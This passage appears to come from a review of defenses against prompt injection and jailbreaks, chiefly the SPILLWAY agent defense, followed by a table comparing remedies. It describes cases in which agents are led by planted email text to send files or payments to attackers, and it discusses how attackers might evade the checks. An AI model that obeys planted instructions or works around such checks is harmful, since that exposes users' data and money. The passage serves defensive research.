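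The most accurate version of the system answered 95% of questions correctly on one collection of documents and 89% on another, compared with 94% and 86% for an ordinary chatbot. But it took 8.7 seconds per question instead of 0.8, and it almost never identified questions that the documents couldn't answer. The design also can't handle a question such as how many days of annual leave and public holidays an employee gets in total, because the summarizer isn't told that a sum is needed. It offers no protection against indirect injection either, because an instruction planted by an outsider who could edit the documents would be an unbroken passage like any other.

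### Limiting what a missed attack can do

Most of these remedies are meant to reduce the share of attacks the selector misses. *SPILLWAY* describes a defense for AI agents that also makes the missed attacks less likely to succeed. One part removes suspicious instructions from the text an agent reads. Before the agent can carry out an action, a separate part checks the destination of anything the action would send.

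The check uses the structure of the data that tools return. An email, for example, has a sender field and a body, and someone who plants an instruction usually controls only free text such as the body. SPILLWAY lets the agent send something to an address if the user named that address, or if a tool returned it in an address field and it doesn't also appear in free text. A few fixed rules allow other cases.

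Suppose the email about Thursday's meeting contains a planted request to forward the budget to a stranger. The sanitizer misses it, and the agent tries to send the file. The check blocks the action because the stranger's address appears only in the body of the email. Rewording the request wouldn't change that, since the check depends on the address and not on the sentence around it.

Some legitimate actions also fail the check, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. A language model can review these refusals and allow the action, unless the address was in text that the sanitizer removed. In a version without the sanitizer, and therefore without this restriction, the reviewing model approved a payment to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. An injection that gets past the sanitizer could reach the reviewing model in the same way,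 so evading the selector may still help an attacker.

The main test used AgentDojo's standard attack on three models and four sets of tasks. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 30.5% of the time on average. With SPILLWAY, none of the 2,847 attempts sent anything to the attacker's target. On the one model where the parts were tested separately, the check alone also stopped every attack. There, the sanitizer mainly helped the agent finish the user's task, because an agent that never reads an injection is less likely to abandon its work. It raised task completion under attack by about 10 percentage points on two of the four sets.

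The complete system hardly affected agents' work when there was no attack. They completed 52.2% of tasks with it and 54.0% without a defense, and it added less than half a second per task in the timing tests. But someone has to declare what each new tool's fields mean before the check can use them.

The SPILLWAY paper also reports tests on replayed injections optimized against other defenses. None of 389 cases from AutoDojo succeeded, but four of those cases had been used to write SPILLWAY's rules. In a fresh set of 144, two succeeded. Injections from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 56.8% of the time without a defense and 0.6% with SPILLWAY, but the agent completed only 26.3% of its tasks with SPILLWAY in place. None of these attackers had adapted to SPILLWAY, so the results are closer to a static evaluation than an adaptive one.

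An attacker who sends the email also controls the sender field, which breaks the assumption behind the check. None of 126 attacks of this kind succeeded against SPILLWAY, but only one had worked on the undefended agent. In that case, the agent never tried to email the attacker after the sanitizer cleaned the text. Without the sanitizer, the agent did try, and the check blocked the email because the attacker had repeated the address in the body. An attacker exploiting the gap on purpose could tell the agent to reply to the sender without including the address, so this test is weak evidence of how well SPILLWAY would stop such an attack.

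The check also covers only destinations, so it wouldn't stop an agent from putting "marmalade" in a summary, reporting the wrong day for a meeting, or sending false information to the right person.

### Comparing the remedies

The knowledge column in this table lists what each remedy allows the attacker to know. An entry there doesn't mean anyone has tested the remedy against an attacker who fully uses that knowledge.

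| Remedy | Attacker may know | Evasion addressed | Cost to ordinary use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation watermarking | All but the key and the alarms | Practice on a copy | Up to 2.2 points on benchmarks | Moderate: adaptive tests with one search method |
| Sentinel | Everything | Hiding from one layer | 50 ms; false alarms uncertain | Weak: adaptive search still evaded it up to 58% of the time |
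| Erase-and-check | Everything | A few added tokens | 2–3% of harmless prompts blocked; many filter runs | Proof for added text; poor results on semantic jailbreaks |
| Highlight & Summarize | The design and all documents | Instructions in a user's question | Slower; no sums or comparisons | Strong against static attacks; adaptive attack argued from an example |
| SPILLWAY | The design, but attacker writes only free text | Missed injections that redirect an action | About 2 points fewer tasks completed | Strong against static and replayed attacks; no attack adapted to it |

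For an agent that handles other people's email, SPILLWAY's approach looks the most promising, because its check can stop a payment to a stranger without having to recognize the instruction behind it. Highlight & Summarize has a similar advantage for a company chatbot with documents it can trust. Both work because the designer can specify safe actions or sources in advance. A general-purpose chatbot has no predefined list of safe answers, so its provider still has to recognize harmful ones. For that, the evidence favors a detector that is harder to copy over a fixed one that anyone can download.
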